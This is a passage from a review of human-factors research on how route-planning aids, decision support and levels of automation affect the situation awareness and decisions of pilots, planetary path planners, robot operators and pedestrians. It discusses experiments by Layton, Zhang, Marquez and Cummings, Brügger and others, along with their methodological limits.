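An early suggestion can also affect which data people examine. On the Portland flight, the sketchers had to build their route one leg at a time. At a point north of the storms, they had to either turn towards Chicago or continue east, so they zoomed in. The close-up showed that turning would take them near the edge of the forecast storms, which made them wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the program's finished route on the national map and thought it looked fine. They could have zoomed in too, but the task didn't require it.

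All 30 pilots looked at the storms on the radar display during the San Antonio case, but those who chose the eastern route apparently failed to imagine how the storms might develop. That would be a failure of projection, the third level of situation awareness, rather than a loss of basic facts. The evidence is indirect, because a pilot can worry about a forecast without mentioning it, and Layton's team did not use SAGAT.

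SAGAT might not have detected the problem anyway. One pilot who had accepted the program's eastern route said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western one. He apparently had the knowledge to reject the recommendation but didn't use it when he was choosing.

### Why letting the pilot decide isn't enough

These pilots had difficulty because the program had already supplied one option, and their reasoning started from there. They stayed involved, comparing routes and checking the weather, and nobody pressed them to accept anything. Passive processing, the explanation that Endsley and Kiris favoured for lost awareness, therefore doesn't describe them well. Their difficulty also counts against the usual argument for decision support, which is that people who make the decision stay involved and will catch the system's mistakes.

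Layton's team found no apparent link between the pilots' performance and how much or what kind of flying they had done, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as a problem for novices. However, the pilots were new to the aid, with about an hour and a half of training. Everyone also had the cases in the same order, so those who received suggestions had seen two sensible ones before the poor one. This is realistic, since real systems would also usually be right, but the pilots might have been more suspicious if the bad route had come first.

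Taking the suggestions away would also have led to some worse routes. In the second case, a flight from Oakland, four of the ten sketchers went south around a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel than going north. Three of the sketchers hadn't checked the winds and didn't realise they would be flying into a headwind. Nineteen of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the program went north. On the San Antonio flight, one sketcher went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed.

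Only one sketcher chose the poor eastern route, and he had no help from the computer. At each navigation point he picked the next leg that looked clearest, and he never compared the full eastern and western routes. Layton and colleagues concluded from cases like his that keeping people involved does not guarantee a good decision. That seems right, and it also means the number of poor choices under each version depends heavily on which flights the researchers pick. If the program's advice had been good on every flight, sketching would have looked like the worst design.

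As a remedy, the team proposed that the program show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They acknowledged that pilots might then fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. They did not test the idea.

Time pressure makes advice more valuable and may make it harder to judge. In *Interaction of automation and time pressure in a route replanning task* (Johnson, Kuchar and colleagues, 2002), people had between 20 and 125 seconds to replan a route. Automation helped most when they had the least time. But people were reluctant to depart from highly automated suggestions even when they could have improved on them significantly, and what the researchers called mid-level automation led to more routing errors than either full automation or none.

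### Choosing an airport in an emergency

A pilot who has to divert must choose an airport as well as a route. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested whether an aid could help with this without putting an answer in front of the pilot. Their 32 professional pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320 with a tablet beside them. All the tablets could show a table of nearby airports with the runway, weather, flying time and remaining fuel for each. Eight pilots used each version:

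- Baseline: the table appeared in an emergency, with no advice.
- Recommendations: the table appeared in an emergency, and the aid recommended up to three airports.
- Continuous support: the table was available from the start of the flight, with possible problems highlighted in yellow or red, but the aid never recommended an airport.
- Both: continuous support in normal flight, then recommendations in an emergency.

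Zhang's team described the aid as AI, but it scored airports with a weighted formula they had tuned by hand. In this respect it is closer to the expert systems of the 1980s than to a trained neural network.

The most revealing scenario tested whether pilots would think to ask about traffic, which the aid did not consider. On a flight from Egypt to Hamburg, they learned about an hour before landing that a power cut had closed Hamburg airport. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but Hanover was filling up because every other flight to Hamburg also needed somewhere to land. The researchers had told the pilots that the aid ignored anything not shown in the table, and any pilot who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room.

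| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

The increase from one pilot to six is the best evidence here that a recommendation can lead experts to a poor choice. Chance would produce an increase this large about 2 percent of the time. The pilots were in no hurry, so lack of time can't explain it. Two of the eight pilots with recommendations did think of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to think for themselves first.

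The case for continuous support is weaker. Three or four poor choices out of eight is fewer than six, but with groups this small the difference could easily be luck. Fisher's test gives a probability of about 16 percent for a drop from six to three. Continuous support may also cause some bias of its own, since four pilots chose Hanover although their aid never recommended it. Zhang and colleagues traced part of this to the aid's highlighting, which can evidently influence a decision even without a recommendation. The runway in Berlin, a good alternative, was slightly wet, and the aid marked it in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wetness in a few words or didn't mention it. Many of those who saw it in red found the colour hard to ignore, even though they knew the runway was safe.

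Another scenario shows why these studies need a group that gets no advice. A passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the aid recommended Casablanca. Four pilots consulted beforehand preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected resistance, but 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Seven of the eight baseline pilots, who got no advice, chose it because it was about ten minutes closer. Without the baseline group, the agreement with the aid would have looked like widespread automation bias.

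The heart attack scenario also suggests that recommendations don't necessarily save time. Pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with only recommendations, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Many of the pilots with both had already settled on Casablanca as where to go if something urgent happened, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. Pilots without that preparation had to check the recommendation before they could trust it.

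Preparation helped less in the other scenarios. When an engine failed on a flight out of Geneva, pilots spent several minutes dealing with it, and by then the aircraft had moved on. Before Hamburg closed, most had prepared for an urgent landing, which wasn't what they needed. Zhang's team didn't test the pilots' situation awareness directly, so the study's evidence that continuous support improves it comes from the pilots' behavior and interviews with nine of them.

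Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the baseline version provided. Sexton's team set out to solve the problem of scattered information with Diverter in the 1980s, and an aid can do that without recommending anything.

Good results with good advice are weak evidence that people would notice a poor route. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) had people fly a simulated fighter mission in which they could accept or refuse an AI's offer to take over navigation, as at the consensual level. Average performance was 64 percent with no assistance, 81 percent with a conventional autopilot and 89 percent with the AI. The pilots also rated the situation as less complex when they had the AI. They may have understood it better, or they may have been dealing with less of it. The difference would matter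 if the AI gave bad advice or stopped working, but the researchers did not test either case.

Several of Zhang's pilots suggested that the aid should withhold its recommendation until they had made their own decision. One said that a captain should likewise ask for the first officer's view before giving his own, because if he names an airport and asks for objections, the first officer will probably agree. Other researchers have found that delaying advice in this way reduces overreliance, but people dislike it, and they get no help while they are making up their minds, which in an emergency may be when they need it most.

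## Did later path-planning and robot-driving studies find the same cost?

Later studies partly agree with the 1995 experiment. People who planned walks on the Moon with a computer's help knew less about the situation when the computer did more of the planning. The results were less clear for people who drove a robot around a home, and experiments on rerouting uncrewed aircraft mostly measured speed and mistakes instead of awareness. A test of recovery needs to switch the automation off without warning and time what people do next, and none of the researchers describe doing this.

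### Planning a walk on the Moon

Marquez and Cummings (2008), in *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, built a planning aid using terrain data from the area around the Moon's Cone Crater and tested it on 27 volunteers, mostly graduate students. The Apollo 14 astronauts had tried to reach the crater's rim on their second Moonwalk, using a laminated paper map. They had trouble telling where they were because the ground was all one colour and the sun was badly placed. Their route was tiring, they fell behind schedule after extra rest stops, and they gave up on reaching the rim.

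The volunteers had up to five minutes to plan each path. It had to run from a start point to a goal, pass through a marked area and avoid obstacles. Everyone used the aid at two levels of automation:

- Lower level: the person placed every waypoint on the map. The program joined the waypoints with straight lines and worked out what the path would cost.
- Higher level: the person placed one waypoint in the marked area. The program found the cheapest path from the start to that point and from there to the goal.

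At both levels, people could move, add or delete waypoints, and they chose which path to submit. The higher level is decision support on Endsley's five-level scale. The lower level is closer to manual control, because the program evaluated paths but never proposed one, much like the sketching tool Layton's team gave pilots. The experiment therefore bears on whether decision support keeps people as well informed as working without recommendations, which the 1995 abstract leaves open.

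### What a path costs

Cost in this experiment meant bad lighting. Marquez and Cummings chose lighting partly because people can usually spot a short path by eye but have no instinct for a well-lit one. They used two formulas. The harder one, the Sun Score, was:

Sun Score = (cos 2θ + 2) × (cos 2φ + 2)

Here θ is the angle between the direction of travel and the direction of the sun, and φ is the sun's height above the horizon minus the slope of the ground, both in degrees. A high score means poor light. The easier formula used only the second bracket, so the direction of travel did not affect the score.

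In an invented example, the ground is level, the sun is 45 degrees up, and a path's score is the sum of the scores for its steps. The second bracket is then cos 90° + 2, or 2. The goal is ten steps away, directly towards the sun. Walking straight there makes θ zero, so the first bracket is 3, each step scores 6, and the path scores 60. Zigzagging at 45 degrees to the sun lowers the first bracket to 2 and the score for each step to 4. The zigzag takes about 14.1 steps, so it scores 56.6, the lowest possible score. Anyone who submitted the straight path would have an error of 6 percent, since 60 is 6 percent more than 56.6.

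Marquez and Cummings calculated errors in this way, by comparing each submitted path with the cheapest one the program could find.

| Average result | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Error with the easier formula | 4.88% | 0.24% |
| Error with the harder formula | 15.53% | 0.25% |
| Time per path | 242 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Awareness questions answered correctly, out of four | 3.19 | 2.33 |

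People generally came within 35 percent of the lowest cost at the lower level and within 2 percent at the higher level, where they also saved about 80 seconds per path. The small errors at the higher level are unsurprising, because the program minimised the same formula that the researchers used to score the answers. On the real Moon, both the map and the formula could be wrong.

### What the planners knew afterwards

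After each path, the volunteers answered two multiple-choice questions. One tested perception, such as by asking them to pick out the sun's position from several drawings. The other tested comprehension, for example by asking how the cost of a path would change if the sun moved round. This method measured what the volunteers remembered after finishing, whereas SAGAT interrupts the task to ask its questions.

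Everyone planned two paths at each level and answered four questions per level. At the lower level, 22 of the 27 people got at least three right, compared with 11 at the higher level. Twelve people got all four right at the lower level, compared with one at the higher level.

This suggests that decision support can reduce awareness even when the person still makes the final choice. The experiment didn't include full automation, so it doesn't show whether decision support is better than full automation.

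Marquez and Cummings think people learned about the problem by experimenting with their paths. At the lower level, they spent between 42 and 50 percent of their time modifying a path, for example by moving a waypoint to see how the cost changed. Engineers call this sensitivity analysis. At the higher level, most people asked for a new path instead of adjusting the one they had. They may have found this quicker, or assumed that any change to the program's path would make it worse.

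But people also spent a third less time on each path at the higher level. Perhaps they knew less because they had looked at the screen for less time. If so, a planner who used the spare 80 seconds to study the map might lose nothing by having the aid. To test this, the researchers would have had to give people the same time at both levels and make them use all of it.

Everyone also used the lower level first, because a pilot study had suggested that starting with the higher level would influence how people planned by hand. Tiredness or harder questions in the second half could explain some of the drop. Practice should have raised later scores, since by the third path people knew that questions were coming and roughly what they would be about. The order probably doesn't explain the whole drop, but the design can't rule that out. Marquez and Cummings also combined the perception and comprehension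 scores, so their results can't confirm the 1995 pattern, in which people kept basic facts but lost track of what those facts meant.

The experiment roughly tested whether people lose awareness because they can't see the reasons for a recommendation. Each volunteer had a map with ordinary contour lines, colours showing the total cost of reaching the goal from each place, or both. The program used these same costs to find its path. If hidden reasons were the problem, people with the coloured map should have kept more awareness at the higher level, but awareness did not differ reliably between the maps. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the groups were small and some people said they didn't know how to use the colours.

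The automation never failed, and it never proposed a bad path between the points it was given. Marquez and Cummings still report automation bias, because people at the higher level didn't look for more information than they needed. That conclusion seems too strong. The program's paths were nearly perfect, so people were right to leave them alone, and the experiment didn't test whether they would have accepted a bad one.

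### How people search for a path

Cummings, Marquez and Roy, in *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, describe a second experiment with the same aid, this time with incorrect costs in some trials. Thirty-four people placed waypoints, and the program calculated the cost of their paths. The four kinds of cost were distance, walking time, the energy an astronaut would use, and a combination of energy and lighting.

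About three-quarters of the participants drew one path and kept adjusting it. The rest drew entirely new paths and compared them. Neither strategy produced reliably lower-cost paths. In *Human-Automation Collaboration*, the doctoral thesis that covers both experiments, Márquez (2007) adds that people who adjusted their paths more had smaller errors.

In the first experiment, the switch from adjusting paths to requesting new ones partly explained people's lower awareness. The second experiment could have tested this explanation by asking people in both groups what they knew, but Cummings and colleagues did not measure awareness. We know only that drawing new paths didn't lead to worse ones.

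Adjusting a path could also waste effort. People had the most trouble minimising walking time, although the researchers had expected them to do worst with the most complicated formula. Average errors were 26 percent for time, 3 percent for distance and 6.5 percent for the combination of energy and lighting. Apollo astronauts walked at 0.4 to 1.6 metres per second, depending on the slope. At those speeds, 100 metres takes from about one minute to more than four, so moving a path slightly onto steeper ground can add a lot of time.

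A graph below the map showed these changes. In one example, a small adjustment changed the walking time by 26 percent, while a larger adjustment to the same path changed the combined cost by only 2.6 percent. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the big swings on the graph made it harder for people to find a good path, even though they spent longer trying. This complicates the idea that feedback and active involvement lead to good decisions.

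In the last two trials, the program used inaccurate formulas for walking time and for the combined cost. The researchers told people this beforehand and showed them examples of how far off the costs might be. The trials therefore tested how people work with an aid they know to be faulty, not whether they would notice a fault or how they would recover from a surprise.

Even with the warning, many people made their paths worse. When the costs were accurate, only 2 percent of submitted paths were worse than the person's first attempt. When the costs were inaccurate, 6 of the 34 people submitted a worse path for walking time, by an average of 17 percent, and 12 did so for the combined cost, by an average of 3 percent. These people had stayed closely involved in planning, but they were judging their changes by inaccurate costs.

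Other participants adapted. Several people with the coloured map said they paid more attention to the plain elevation profile once they knew not to trust the costs.

### Driving a robot around a home

People planning a path can stop and think, but someone driving a robot has to steer and look around at the same time. Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, studied this with a wheeled robot that carried a camera and a screen. Twenty people each played a caregiver visiting an older person remotely. From another room, they sent the robot around a mock home, where a second robot stood in for the resident.

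With assisted driving, the person steered by pointing at the video picture, and the robot slowed down near obstacles. With autonomous navigation, the person clicked a spot on a map and the robot planned a path and drove there, though the person could take over the steering at any time.

Everyone did two tasks in each mode. In the simple one, they found the resident, had a short scripted conversation and drove back. In the complex one, they had to find the resident's charger and check that it was plugged in, see whether the front door was shut and the kitchen tap was running, and look for anything on the floor that could cause a fall.

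| Result | Simple task, assisted | Simple task, autonomous | Complex task, assisted | Complex task, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who completed every step, out of 20 | 19 | 17 | 10 | 11 |
| Own rating of performance, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 4.32 | 4.50 | 4.16 |
| How many aspects they concentrated on, 1 to 7 | 3.63 | 2.79 | 3.15 | 3.58 |
| Information they felt they gained, 1 to 7 | 5.58 | 5.53 | 5.25 | 5.42 |

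Olatunji's team concluded that in the complex task, assisted driving gave better performance but autonomous navigation gave better awareness. This doesn't fit well with the simple account that keeping control makes people better informed, which in turn improves their performance. If the people who steered did better while knowing less, greater awareness can't be the reason.

One possible explanation is that steering uses up attention. Someone steering a robot past a table has less attention to spare for the kitchen tap. Autonomous navigation took away the steering but left the person with the inspection, so they still had reason to look around. In the Moon experiment, by contrast, people needed to understand the sun's position and the cost formula to plan a path, and the higher level removed most of that need. Automation may harm awareness mainly when it takes over the task that people needed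 the information for. That would also fit the 1995 experiment, where the expert system took over the navigation decision, but none of these experiments was designed to test this idea.

The robot study is also too weak to support much of an argument. Its performance advantage comes from people's ratings of themselves. Almost the same number of people completed every step in both modes, and in both tasks the small differences went against the ratings. Even these counts are hard to interpret, because the researchers credited a completion to assisted driving if someone in the autonomous condition did more than half of the task by steering.

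The evidence on awareness has similar problems. It comes from three self-report questions, and only the one about concentration showed a reliable reversal between the tasks. Concentrating on many things could mean that people were well informed, or that they were worrying about the robot when they wanted to look for the tap. In the complex task, nine of the 20 people spotted an object placed in the robot's path when using autonomous navigation, and eight did when using assisted driving, which is hardly a difference. Some people skipped the check of the floor, possibly because they assumed they had already seen most of it. If so, they would have had no reason to rate their awareness low.

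The published statistics also contain at least one error. Olatunji and colleagues report a reliable combined effect of automation and task difficulty on mental demand, with an F value of 1.589 and a p value of 0.009. For their sample, that F value corresponds to a p value of about 0.21.

The robot had some unplanned failures. Its laser scanned at only one height, so the robot occasionally hit objects that stuck out above or below the beam. It also sometimes got stuck between obstacles. Twelve people took over the steering, nine of them during the complex task. Some did so because the robot was stuck, others because they weren't sure what it was doing or wanted a better view. Six handed control back after sorting out the problem, and the other six kept switching back and forth until they finished.

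These takeovers are the closest thing to recovery in the study, and they arose more naturally than a scheduled failure would. But the researchers did not report how quickly people responded to a fault or whether those who knew more about the room responded better. Some people who took over complained that the robot hadn't given them enough information to act promptly, which suggests that poor feedback was at least part of the problem.

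### Rerouting ships and uncrewed aircraft

Much of the appeal of automated routing is speed. Cummings and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which expert maritime planners needed minutes to solve a simple routing problem that an algorithm solved in seconds. They cite it only for the time difference, which is not evidence of what the planners would have known about the algorithm's route or how they would have coped without it.

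The saving can disappear if people have to check the answer. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise a series of US Air Force experiments with simulated uncrewed aircraft. The first, apparently the one Calhoun, Draper and Ruff published in 2009, compared three levels of automation for rerouting one aircraft or three. The aid sometimes made mistakes, and people took longer when automation was high because they spent time checking what it had done.

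In the Moon experiment, by contrast, more automation saved 80 seconds per path. The Moon planners had an aid that was always right and little reason to check it. The aircraft operators apparently did check, which used up the time that automation was meant to save. Their slowness isn't evidence of low awareness, and the summary doesn't cover awareness. The delay also differs from the one Endsley and Kiris found, which came after their expert system had failed.

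In a later experiment in the series, operators assigned new photography tasks to the aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft to carry them out. Each job had either low or high automation, and people finished both jobs faster when the levels matched. After a busier version of the experiment, Ruff and Calhoun suggested that people with mixed levels lost track of how much the automation was doing at each stage. If they are right, operators need to be aware of the state of the automation as well as the aircraft and the route. A designer who picks the best level for each job separately could then end up with a confusing combination.

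The busier experiment also came closest to testing what happens when automation goes wrong without warning. People seemed to become complacent at the higher level of automation. For instance, they missed a routing error after a run of reliable trials. The aid's reliability made less difference at the lower level, where people did more of the work themselves. This supports the idea that keeping operators involved protects them from the aid's mistakes, although the summary doesn't quantify the benefit.

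These operators missed an error, while those in the first experiment spent extra time looking for errors. The two findings may be compatible, because people who keep catching an aid's mistakes have a reason to go on checking, and a long run of good routes removes that reason. Pilots in the San Antonio flight may also have checked less because they had seen two sensible suggestions before the poor one.

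A cockpit experiment by Chen and Pritchett (2001), which Marquez and Cummings describe, also included bad information. Pilots planned an emergency flight path with charts alone, with a planning aid, or with an aid that came with a ready-made plan. Some accepted wrong information from the aid. Pilots performed worst with the aid that had no ready-made plan, worse even than with charts alone.

Ruff and Calhoun also describe a faster way to set routes that still leaves the choice of path to the operator. The operator uses a stick and throttle to bend a line that extends from the aircraft's nose on the map, and the aircraft then follows that line by itself. Operators could usually set a path in under a minute, and the researchers estimated that this would take about 90 percent less of their attention than flying by hand. The operator still has to work out where the aircraft should go, so if choosing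 a route is what keeps people informed, this design should preserve more awareness than one in which the system proposes the route. The experiment did not test this prediction, because it measured only how long operators took to draw the paths.

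## What do travellers know once their navigation aid is taken away?

A walker whose phone battery dies is in much the same position as an operator whose expert system has failed. He has been following a program's route and now has to rely on whatever he noticed along the way. Researchers have tested how well people manage in this position by giving them different amounts of help and then taking it away. In two of the experiments, people who had done some of the work themselves found their way better afterwards. But the experiments that left more of the route-finding to the walker showed no clear benefit.

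### Knowing a place and knowing a situation

These researchers mostly measure spatial knowledge, which is what people remember about a place. Psychologists originally divided it into three types. Landmark knowledge is recognising a bus stop you have passed before. Route knowledge is knowing to turn left there. Layout knowledge, which psychologists call survey knowledge, is knowing where the bus stop is in relation to the station, so you can work out a shortcut between them.

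Situation awareness overlaps with this but goes out of date much faster. In the invented diversion, the pilot's knowledge of where the coastal airports are will still be good next month, while her knowledge that the gap in the storms is closing will be useless in a few hours. She needs both, because a warning about the northern airspace means little to her if she doesn't know which routes cross it.

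People using a navigation aid can know where they are without remembering much of the route. Someone following a blue dot on a phone knows his exact position, but if the phone stops working, he may not recognise the street he has just walked down.

A good score on one test of spatial knowledge doesn't guarantee a good score on another, even when the two tests measure closely related knowledge. In *Supporting spatial orientation during route following through dynamic maps*, an exploratory study, people followed a new route through an urban area with a digital map. One version of the map showed the directions of off-screen landmarks. People with this version pointed to landmarks most accurately, but they didn't seem to know the layout any better. *Using a picture (or a thousand words) for supporting spatial knowledge* reports roughly the reverse from a virtual environment. People with a map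 could reconstruct the layout better than people with verbal directions or no aid, but they pointed no more accurately. Pointing is only a rough stand-in for situation awareness, since it also draws on memory.

### Asking for your position

In 2007, Parush, Ahuvia and Erev published an experiment in which people found their way around a virtual building with an aid that showed their position either all the time or only when they asked. The researchers also interrupted people now and then with orientation quizzes, which made them work out where they were. Afterwards, people had to get around the same building without the aid.

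Waters and Winter (2011) report in *A wayfinding aid to increase navigator independence* that people who had the quizzes and had to ask for their position did better on this unaided test than people who received their position automatically. They were also better at judging the directions of targets from still pictures of the building.

This fits the idea that people stop keeping track of their position when they know a screen will show it. But people who were quizzed on where they were also practised the skill that the final test measures, so they might do better on it even if requesting their position didn't help them. The distinction matters to designers because a phone can quiz its user and still show the blue dot all the time.

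Waters and Winter object that the experiment didn't measure how much attention the extra work took up, and suggest adding hazards for people to avoid. A distracted walker is safe in a virtual building but might step in front of a car on a real street.

### A walk in Zurich, and back again

In *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?*, Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant (2019) tested this outdoors. They had 64 people, mostly first-year students, walk an 800-metre route with 14 intersections and six turns through an unfamiliar part of Zurich. Everyone carried a tablet with the route marked on a map and had to reach the end as quickly as possible without running. The researchers then asked them to imagine that they had lost their keys and that the battery was flat, and to walk back the same way from memory. The walkers had known that a second task was coming, but not what it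 was.

The tablets differed in two ways. Half of the walkers always saw their position as a blue dot, while the other half had to press a button to see it for ten seconds. Half of each group also had to pick three places relevant to the route and type a short description of each. For the rest, the tablet vibrated near three landmarks that the researchers had picked and showed a description on the map. This made four groups of 16.

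Nobody took a wrong turn on the way out. On the way back, 22 people did:

| Landmarks | Position | Took at least one wrong turn |
|---|---|---|
| Walker chose and described them | On request | 3 of 16 |
| Walker chose and described them | Always shown | 3 of 16 |
| Tablet announced them | On request | 10 of 16 |
| Tablet announced them | Always shown | 6 of 16 |

People who described their own landmarks went wrong much less often (6 of 32, or 19 percent) than people who received announcements (16 of 32, or 50 percent). By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 2 percent of the time. Brügger and colleagues instead compared the number of mistakes across all four groups and also found a reliable difference (p = 0.034).

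Having to ask for one's position didn't help. Thirteen of the 32 people who had to press the button went wrong, compared with nine of the 32 who always saw the dot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group that did worst had announcements and the button, although Brügger and colleagues had expected the most automated tablet to do the most harm. The experiment didn't exactly repeat the one in the virtual building, but it suggests that the quizzes explain that earlier result better than the requests do.

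The worst group pressed the button a median of 14 times, compared with three times for people who had the same button but were also describing landmarks. Brügger and colleagues suggest that the button drew their attention to the tablet and away from the street. If so, a feature that gives people more control over an aid can leave them knowing less about where they are going.

The evidence for this explanation is thin, though. The walkers wore eye-tracking glasses, but only 26 of the 64 recordings were usable, and the researchers analysed how long people looked at things without identifying what they were looking at. The worst group had also rated their own sense of direction lowest, on average, beforehand. The groups' ratings did not differ reliably, but a few poor navigators could have noticeably worsened the results of a group of 16.

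It is also unclear why walkers who described landmarks made fewer mistakes. Every walker either wrote descriptions or received announcements, so the writing may have helped or the announcements may have done harm. A fifth group with only the map would have helped settle this. The instructions may also have played a part, because asking people to note places relevant to a route is close to asking them to learn it. Brügger and colleagues cite earlier research by Chrastil and Warren in which people who knew they had to learn a route remembered it better.

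The experiment suggests that people learn more when they choose what to notice. It did not test the effect of choosing the route, because none of the 64 people did so.

### Mistakes without delay

The four groups took about the same time in both directions. The walk out averaged just over nine minutes, even though the people who wrote descriptions stopped two or three times to type. The walk back averaged a little over eight minutes, and the groups barely differed (p = 0.997).

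This looks like the opposite of the 1995 navigation experiment, in which Endsley and Kiris reported slower decisions but gave no result for accuracy. However, walking time is a poor measure of decision time, because a few seconds of doubt at a corner add little to an eight-minute walk. People who had received announcements hesitated about 1.2 times each on the way back, compared with about 0.5 times for the others. Brügger and colleagues don't report a significance test for that difference, but it may reflect slower decisions that don't show up in the total times.

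The walkers were poor judges of how much they had learned. On average, every group rated the walk back fairly easy beforehand and even easier afterwards, although the experimenter had called more than a third of the walkers back from a wrong turn. The ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, so a designer who relied on users' opinions would have missed the difference between the tablets.

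Retracing a route is easier than coping with many real breakdowns. These walkers had already arrived and had just seen every street they needed, and nothing important had changed. A pilot whose expert system fails during a diversion needs current information to make a new decision. Even a walker whose phone dies halfway needs to know about the streets ahead, and remembering the landmarks he has passed won't help much. Having studied the whole route before setting out would help him more.

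### Leaving more of the route to the walker

Many people already walk with a map of the whole route. For *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* (2026), Savino, de Bellis and colleagues surveyed 222 Americans who use navigation apps on foot. Forty-four percent preferred the route preview, the map an app displays before turn-by-turn directions start. In familiar areas, 76 percent preferred it.

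Savino's team then compared the two modes in a field experiment with 195 students recently enrolled at Monash University in Melbourne. Each student walked a route of about 1.5 kilometres using Google Maps in one of the modes, while another student followed and counted mistakes and glances at the phone. Afterwards, the walkers drew the route from memory.

| Average result | Route preview | Turn-by-turn |
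|---|---|---|
| Navigation errors | 1.05 | 1.27 |
| Glances at the phone | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| Turns drawn correctly | 87.1% | 86.1% |
| Directional changes drawn correctly | 84.4% | 81.5% |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. On a route with ten turns, the difference in correct turns is about a tenth of a turn. Savino and colleagues calculated that the experiment was large enough to detect a large effect but that they would have needed 368 people to detect a medium one, so they could have missed a modest benefit. About 31 percent of the students said they were familiar with their route and may have been drawing streets they already knew.

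This is weak evidence against keeping people involved, because the two modes may have involved them to a similar degree. In both, the app chose the route, the phone showed the walker's position, and people looked at their phones about equally often.

Mazurkiewicz (2023) tested a bigger change, a system called Free Choice Navigation that gives fewer instructions and lets walkers make more of the decisions at junctions. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether choosing a route keeps people informed. The walkers gained about as much spatial knowledge as people with turn-by-turn directions, but only the turn-by-turn group had a map. Making the choices may have compensated for the missing map, or neither may have mattered much.

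Some older experiments found clearer harm to people's knowledge of a place, but they often varied more than the amount of help people received. *Smartphones and Cognition*, a review, describes one by Burnett and Lee in which people drove around a simulated neighbourhood. Half of them studied a map for as long as they liked before setting off. The others saw the map for 20 seconds and then followed spoken directions. Waters and Winter report that the guided drivers remembered fewer scenes, were worse at putting them in order, and drew less accurate maps. But people who study a map for longer should know a place better even if spoken directions do no harm.

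The problem can also lie in the device itself. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that Ishikawa's team found a GPS device inferior to a paper map in 2008. The researchers attributed this partly to people's unfamiliarity with the technology and partly to a screen that couldn't always show the walker and the destination together. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to have affected the Melbourne students, most of whom used a navigation app at least once a week.

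In *Evaluating Motion Constraints for 3D Wayfinding in Immersive and Desktop Virtual Environments*, Elmqvist and Tudoreanu (2008) found that people remembered more of a virtual environment when the computer guided their movement through it. Steering through a three-dimensional scene takes effort, so the guidance may have freed people to look around, as autonomous driving may have done for the people inspecting a home by robot.

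All of these experiments tested people after a short exposure, and regular use might have different effects. Waters and Winter mention a study of novice taxi drivers in Spain, most of whom essentially no longer needed their navigation devices after a period of learning. They caution that taxi drivers navigate constantly, so people who use a device only occasionally may not become independent of it in the same way.

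## Did intermediate levels help in tasks other than navigation?

Most of the walkers in these experiments followed routes that someone else had chosen, so we can learn little from them about how making a decision affects the person who makes it. Other researchers have tested this more directly with tasks that involve no navigation: clearing moving targets off a screen, managing the air supply of a simulated space capsule, and running a simulated chemical plant. People tended to take over better after a failure if they had still been carrying out actions by hand, but awareness didn't follow the same pattern. In one experiment, people understood the situation best when the computer made or shared the choices, the opposite of what we would expect from the 1995 experiment.

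### Ten levels from four functions

Endsley's five levels describe a single decision and who acts on it. Endsley and Kaber wanted a scale that would also suit factories, air traffic control and remotely operated robots, so they split the operator's work into four functions:

- Monitoring: scanning the displays to see what state the system is in.
- Generating: coming up with options or strategies.
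- Selecting: deciding on one of them.
- Implementing: carrying it out.

Kaber and Endsley list ten ways of dividing these functions between a person and a computer:

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
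| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

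The person's control doesn't fall steadily as the level number rises. The person and the computer share the choice in Blended Decision Making, but at the next level up, Rigid System, the person makes the choice, though now only among the computer's options.

The scale is useful because some of its levels differ in just one function. Batch Processing is the same as Action Support except that the computer does all the implementing. Decision Support, Blended Decision Making and Automated Decision Making differ only in who selects. Comparing levels like these should show which function matters. The five-level scale is less suited to this because an operator who moves from decision support to the consensual level gives up the action and part of the choice at once.

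### Too many targets

The 30 students in Kaber and Endsley's study watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for each one that reached a deadline at the centre. Partly eliminating a box earned nothing. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy for choosing which ones to deal with and in what order.

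Each student did two trials with automation failures and two with SAGAT freezes, for a total of 60 of each type. If the researchers spread these evenly over the ten levels, each level had only six trials of each type, so the broad patterns are more reliable than the result for any one level.

While the automation worked, the students dealt with the most boxes at Action Support and Batch Processing, where they planned and the computer helped carry out the plan. They let the most boxes through under Manual Control.

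Planning jointly with the computer reduced the number of boxes the students dealt with. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that joint planning was worse than planning by either the person or the computer alone. Kaber and Endsley think joint planning may have overloaded the students. The students still had to think of strategies, and presumably also had to read the computer's suggestions and compare them with their own while the boxes kept moving.

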